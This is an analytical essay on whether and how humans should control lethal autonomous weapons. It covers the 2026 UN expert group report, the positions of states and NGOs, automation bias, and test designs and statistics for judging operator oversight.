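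On 4 September 2026, the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, adopted a final report by consensus. Paragraph 25, quoted in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), covers any system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and without intervention by its operator. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair stressed that a system's capability matters, regardless of what its designers intended. Read literally, the text would cover a remote gun that can fire by itself, even when a soldier approves every shot. It doesn't cover a gun that can't fire without the soldier, or most of the weapons in the experiments.

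The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to ensure this through measures including a responsible chain of command, limits on the area, duration and number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September 2026, asked states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The request seems to have failed, because on the last day Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text, a word order in which "human" need not apply to "control".

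Türkiye also stated for the record that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Russia's view that each state should choose its own forms of control. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute. These statements show that the states still disagreed about what the agreed wording requires.

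Under the December 2025 draft, states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft set no test and no limit on how often operators may follow wrong advice, so a government could comply with a minimal change to its training. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the line in its statement *Box IV* (2026) but wanted the measures in that part of the draft to become legal obligations. Delegations were still rewriting the draft in the final week, so anyone quoting the line as agreed language should first check it against the final report, which the UN disarmament office lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

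At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed turning the report into a mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. All decisions need consensus among the treaty's 128 parties, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the general law of war applies to them as to any other weapon.

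### A person must decide on each attack

ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) argues that machines should not decide who lives or dies, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) refers to a loss of human dignity. On this view, it is wrong for software to match a figure in a window to a target profile and fire, even if the figure was a gunman, because nobody has considered the victim as a person. Experiments can't settle this moral claim or the related legal claim that, because the law of war binds people and not machines, a person must make the judgment when the attack happens.

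Neither organisation demands a human decision for every attack. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack objects only if those objects are military by nature, such as tanks, warships or military radars.

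The ICRC also claims that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon used against people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Experimenters can test this claim by running targeting software, without an operator, on recordings of people who surrender, collapse or carry odd objects, and scoring each shot against an answer key based on the rules. Trained soldiers should judge the same recordings, because a high error rate for the software means something different if the soldiers' rate is just as high.

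Opponents reply that a soldier with three seconds and a blurred picture may not consider the victim as a person either. They can also point out that a law that requires only human authorisation is easy to satisfy. The deferential operator in the earlier invented example approved 60 percent of the software's wrong marks, but would still satisfy such a law by deciding on each attack. Supporters can accept this and still want the requirement, because poor human decisions are a reason to improve the conditions in which people decide, but they then have to say what those conditions are.

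### Judgment before launch can be enough

The United States, Türkiye and Russia each hold a version of the view that humans need not exercise judgment at the moment of each attack. Russia and the United States also oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

The best argument for this view is that the last person to see a target often isn't the best judge of it. A commander planning an attack may have an hour, several sources of intelligence and a lawyer, while the gunner has a small image and a few seconds. If the commander limits the weapon to armoured vehicles in one valley for 30 minutes, that may protect more civilians than a hurried approval would. In missile defence, there may be no time for anyone to approve each shot.

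Whether a commander can meet the duties of distinction and proportionality in advance is a legal question. The factual premise is that the commander can predict what the weapon will meet. This depends on the target and on the delay. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a bus has a 0.5 percent chance of returning to civilian use in each minute. The chance that it is civilian after 20 minutes is

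1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5 percent

and after two hours it is 45 percent. A tank hardly ever becomes a civilian object, so the same delay matters much less, although its crew may surrender. This is a good factual reason for the ICRC's limit to objects that are military by nature, and people who reject the ICRC's moral argument could still accept it. An earlier version of the UN draft contained this limit, but the negotiators had removed it by August 2026.

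To test the premise, experimenters could ask officers to set the area, time limit and permitted target types for a simulated autonomous weapon, and to predict how many forbidden targets it will attack. Conditions would then change during the simulated mission, with passengers leaving buses, crews surrendering and villagers returning home. If the officers predict one wrong attack in a hundred and the weapon makes ten, they exercised judgment, but it was badly informed. The result would also be relevant to the December 2025 draft, which prohibits using a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited".

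Human Rights Watch replies that time and area limits should support human control over a weapon and can't replace it. It wants an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. A more practical objection is that the directive sets no minimum for "appropriate" judgment. If the department can call any amount appropriate, no test result could show that a weapon violates this requirement.

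### Approval is weak without time, information and training

Hawley, Douer and Meyer, and Stop Killer Robots disagree about much else, but they all worry that a person's approval of an attack may look like a safeguard without stopping many wrong attacks. Hawley reached this view after decades of work on Patriot crews, and Douer and Meyer reached it through a mathematical model. Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, considers automation bias a threat to meaningful human control.

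The moral premises are that people should judge a safeguard by the harm it prevents, and that it is unfair to blame an operator who had no real chance to prevent that harm. Someone who values the human decision for its own sake can reject the first premise, and experiments can't show which view is right.

There is good evidence for the first part of the factual premise, that people sometimes follow wrong advice on targets, although the size of the effect varied greatly between experiments. There is much less evidence on the second part, how far better conditions would help operators of real weapons, because the experiments on AI advice differed in time, information and training all at once.

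A suitable experiment would vary time, information and training separately. For instance, soldiers could have either five or 20 seconds, see either the software's own picture or a second camera's, and receive either ordinary training or practice in catching the software's typical mistakes. This would make eight groups, each of which would judge both right and wrong marks.

Commanders may reply that these conditions have drawbacks. Twenty seconds is a long time if the figure in the window is about to fire at a patrol, and Patriot batteries launched no missiles while they had to wait for permission after their second shootdown. But even a weak safeguard can be useful. The deferential operator blocked 20 of the machine's 50 wrong engagements. If better conditions were impossible, removing the operator would have been worse in that example, unless wrongly sparing enemies did more harm than those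 20 engagements would have done.

The US directive already requires training and understandable controls, and the December 2025 draft calls for both to reduce the risk of unintended engagements. Both texts therefore partly reflect the argument. Neither specifies how much time an operator needs or how many wrong suggestions the operator must be able to catch.

### Machines may make fewer mistaken engagements

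The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that a robot could come to follow the law of war better than a soldier does. A robot doesn't need to fire to protect itself, so it can wait to see what a person in a window is holding. It also doesn't shoot out of anger or exhaustion. Russia similarly said at the September 2026 meeting that autonomous weapons have large advantages for compliance with the law.

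Someone who thinks only the number of wrongful deaths matters will want the machine to decide wherever it makes fewer mistakes, but someone who holds the dignity view will object even then. An ICRC lawyer and a robotics engineer could therefore agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether to field the weapon.

A machine may be better than a person at recognising a known type of tank and worse at recognising a surrender, so the two should be compared on each task separately. Removing the operator would be justified only if the machine alone made fewer mistaken attacks than both the person alone and the two together, on the same targets and at similar hit rates. Each result needs a date and a software version, because a failure in 2020 is weak evidence of how software performs in late 2026.

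Critics of machine decisions have a good argument that software errors are more likely to cluster than human ones. Suppose 1,000 remote guns each meet one civilian a day, and human operators and software both wrongly fire at 1 percent of civilians on average. The operators would typically make about ten errors a day, mostly unrelated. If all the guns run the same software, it may make no errors for months and then fire at every farmer who carries a new kind of irrigation pipe. An enemy who discovers a consistent error could also exploit it, for instance by hiding weapons in a shape that the software always classifies as harmless.

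People share blind spots too. Most of the Australian cadets shot people who were carrying an oddly shaped camera, and better-trained software might have recognised the camera. Experimenters should therefore include objects that neither the developers nor the operators have seen, and report the worst result for any kind of target as well as the average. If the machine does much better than people on a well-defined task, that would support using it for that task, or using a machine that can only block attacks, like the one Devitt and colleagues proposed. People who insist on human consent could accept a machine that only blocks attacks.

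### Safeguards across the whole targeting process

Larry Lewis of CNA, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, argued in *Redefining Human Control* (2018) that militaries need human involvement and safeguards across the whole targeting process, from planning and intelligence to learning from incidents afterwards. People at the trigger have killed civilians and friendly troops in many ordinary operations, often because something had gone wrong earlier. Lewis therefore considered the debate too narrow, since much of it concerns the moment of firing and diplomats often treated human control of the trigger as the way to keep autonomous weapons safe.

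The real cases fit this argument well. At Minab, the decisive step would have been checking the target record. The Patriot crews needed better training and a different firing mode before the radar showed anything, and on the Gettysburg, someone needed to order a ceasefire after the first missile.

A simple calculation shows why an earlier safeguard can matter more. Suppose ten protected buildings are wrongly on a target list. A check of the records catches 80 percent of such errors, an analyst catches half of those that remain, and the operator catches only 20 percent of what is left, because the buildings look like barracks from above. The expected number of wrong attacks is

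10 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8

Doubling the operator's share to 40 percent reduces this to 0.6. Raising the records check's share from 80 to 90 percent instead reduces it to 0.4. The calculation assumes that each check catches the same share of the mistakes that reach it, whichever mistakes the earlier checks have missed. If the analyst and the operator both consult the record that put the building on the list, they may catch almost nothing.

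One objection is that spreading control over many people makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. The analyst and the planner may each assume that the other checks the record. Making one named person responsible for each check would reduce this risk.

Campaigners for human control have another reason to be wary, because a government could use the argument to defend removing the person at the trigger, although the argument doesn't support doing so. However careful the planners were, only someone or something watching the target at the end can notice that a soldier has just raised his hands. Lewis's evidence shows that a final human check is not enough, but the check may still be necessary.

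The new UN wording might extend legal review to the earlier stages. EJIL: Talk! points out that paragraph 25 describes weapons and components "operating together" but does not require a component to be necessary for the weapon to work. Software that finds candidate targets for an autonomous weapon could then count as part of the weapon, and might need the review that Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. It is unclear whether the expert group intended this.

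Most experiments can't test Lewis's argument because they start when a target appears. A better design would have a planner, an analyst, a commander and a gunner carry out a mission together. The experimenters would put a wrong entry in the target list in some runs, a false radio report in others and a wrong software label in the rest, then record who catches each error. If gunners catch most wrong labels but almost no wrong list entries, giving them more training would do little to prevent mistakes caused by bad lists.

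### Questions for assessing an oversight arrangement

Inspectors, legislators and commanders can ask the following questions without first settling the moral dispute. The answers should come from tests and logs, since manuals describe only what operators are supposed to do.

**Can the operator verify the target?** The operator needs evidence other than the machine's label, such as a second sensor, a zoom control or a newer record of the building. Testers can check whether that evidence is good enough by showing operators targets that the machine marked wrongly, with the label removed and no deadline. If operators recognise only 70 percent of these targets as forbidden, more time will not help, and they need a better view or better training.

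To judge oversight, an assessor needs to know how much time the operator has for each mark in the busiest hour. That time should be measured from when the operator first sees the mark to the last moment when a refusal still has an effect. If a proper check takes 90 seconds, one operator can check 40 marks an hour, so 20 go unchecked when 60 appear. The gun will attack those 20 if it fires unless the operator vetoes, but not if it needs the operator's approval.

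**How often do operators refuse wrong suggestions in tests?** A high approval rate in service proves little, because the machine may usually be right. Testers have to insert wrong suggestions that the operators don't expect. Airport security does something similar by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, but for a gun this should happen only in exercises, with the weapon unable to fire. The number of wrong suggestions matters as well. An operator who refuses all of ten could still have a true refusal rate as low as 74 percent, because

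0.74¹⁰ = 0.05

Operators would have to refuse 59 out of 59 wrong suggestions to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they refuse more than 95 percent of such suggestions. The report should also state how many correct suggestions they refused.

Operators need the software's error rates to decide how far to rely on it, and commanders need them to decide where to use it. Both need separate rates for false alarms and misses, broken down by target type and conditions. A military has a fair reason to keep these figures from an enemy who could exploit them, but this doesn't justify withholding them from inspectors with security clearance. Someone must have the authority to suspend the weapon if the rates get worse. A software update should lead to new tests, because the old rates may no longer apply.

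**What happens to an operator who declines to fire?** Penalties can change decisions even if operators see the target equally well. Take an operator with a d' of 2 who sees equal numbers of enemies and civilians and considers both kinds of error equally bad. The best criterion is 0, and the operator fires at 16 percent of civilians. If fear of punishment makes sparing an enemy seem four times as costly as before, the operator's preferred criterion falls by

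ln(4) / 2 = 0.69

and the operator fires at 38 percent of civilians. The rules should therefore protect an honest refusal that turns out to be wrong, at least as well as they protect an honest decision to fire. To check whether they do, an assessor can ask for a list of the past year's refusals, including those that let a real enemy escape, and find out what happened to the people who made them.
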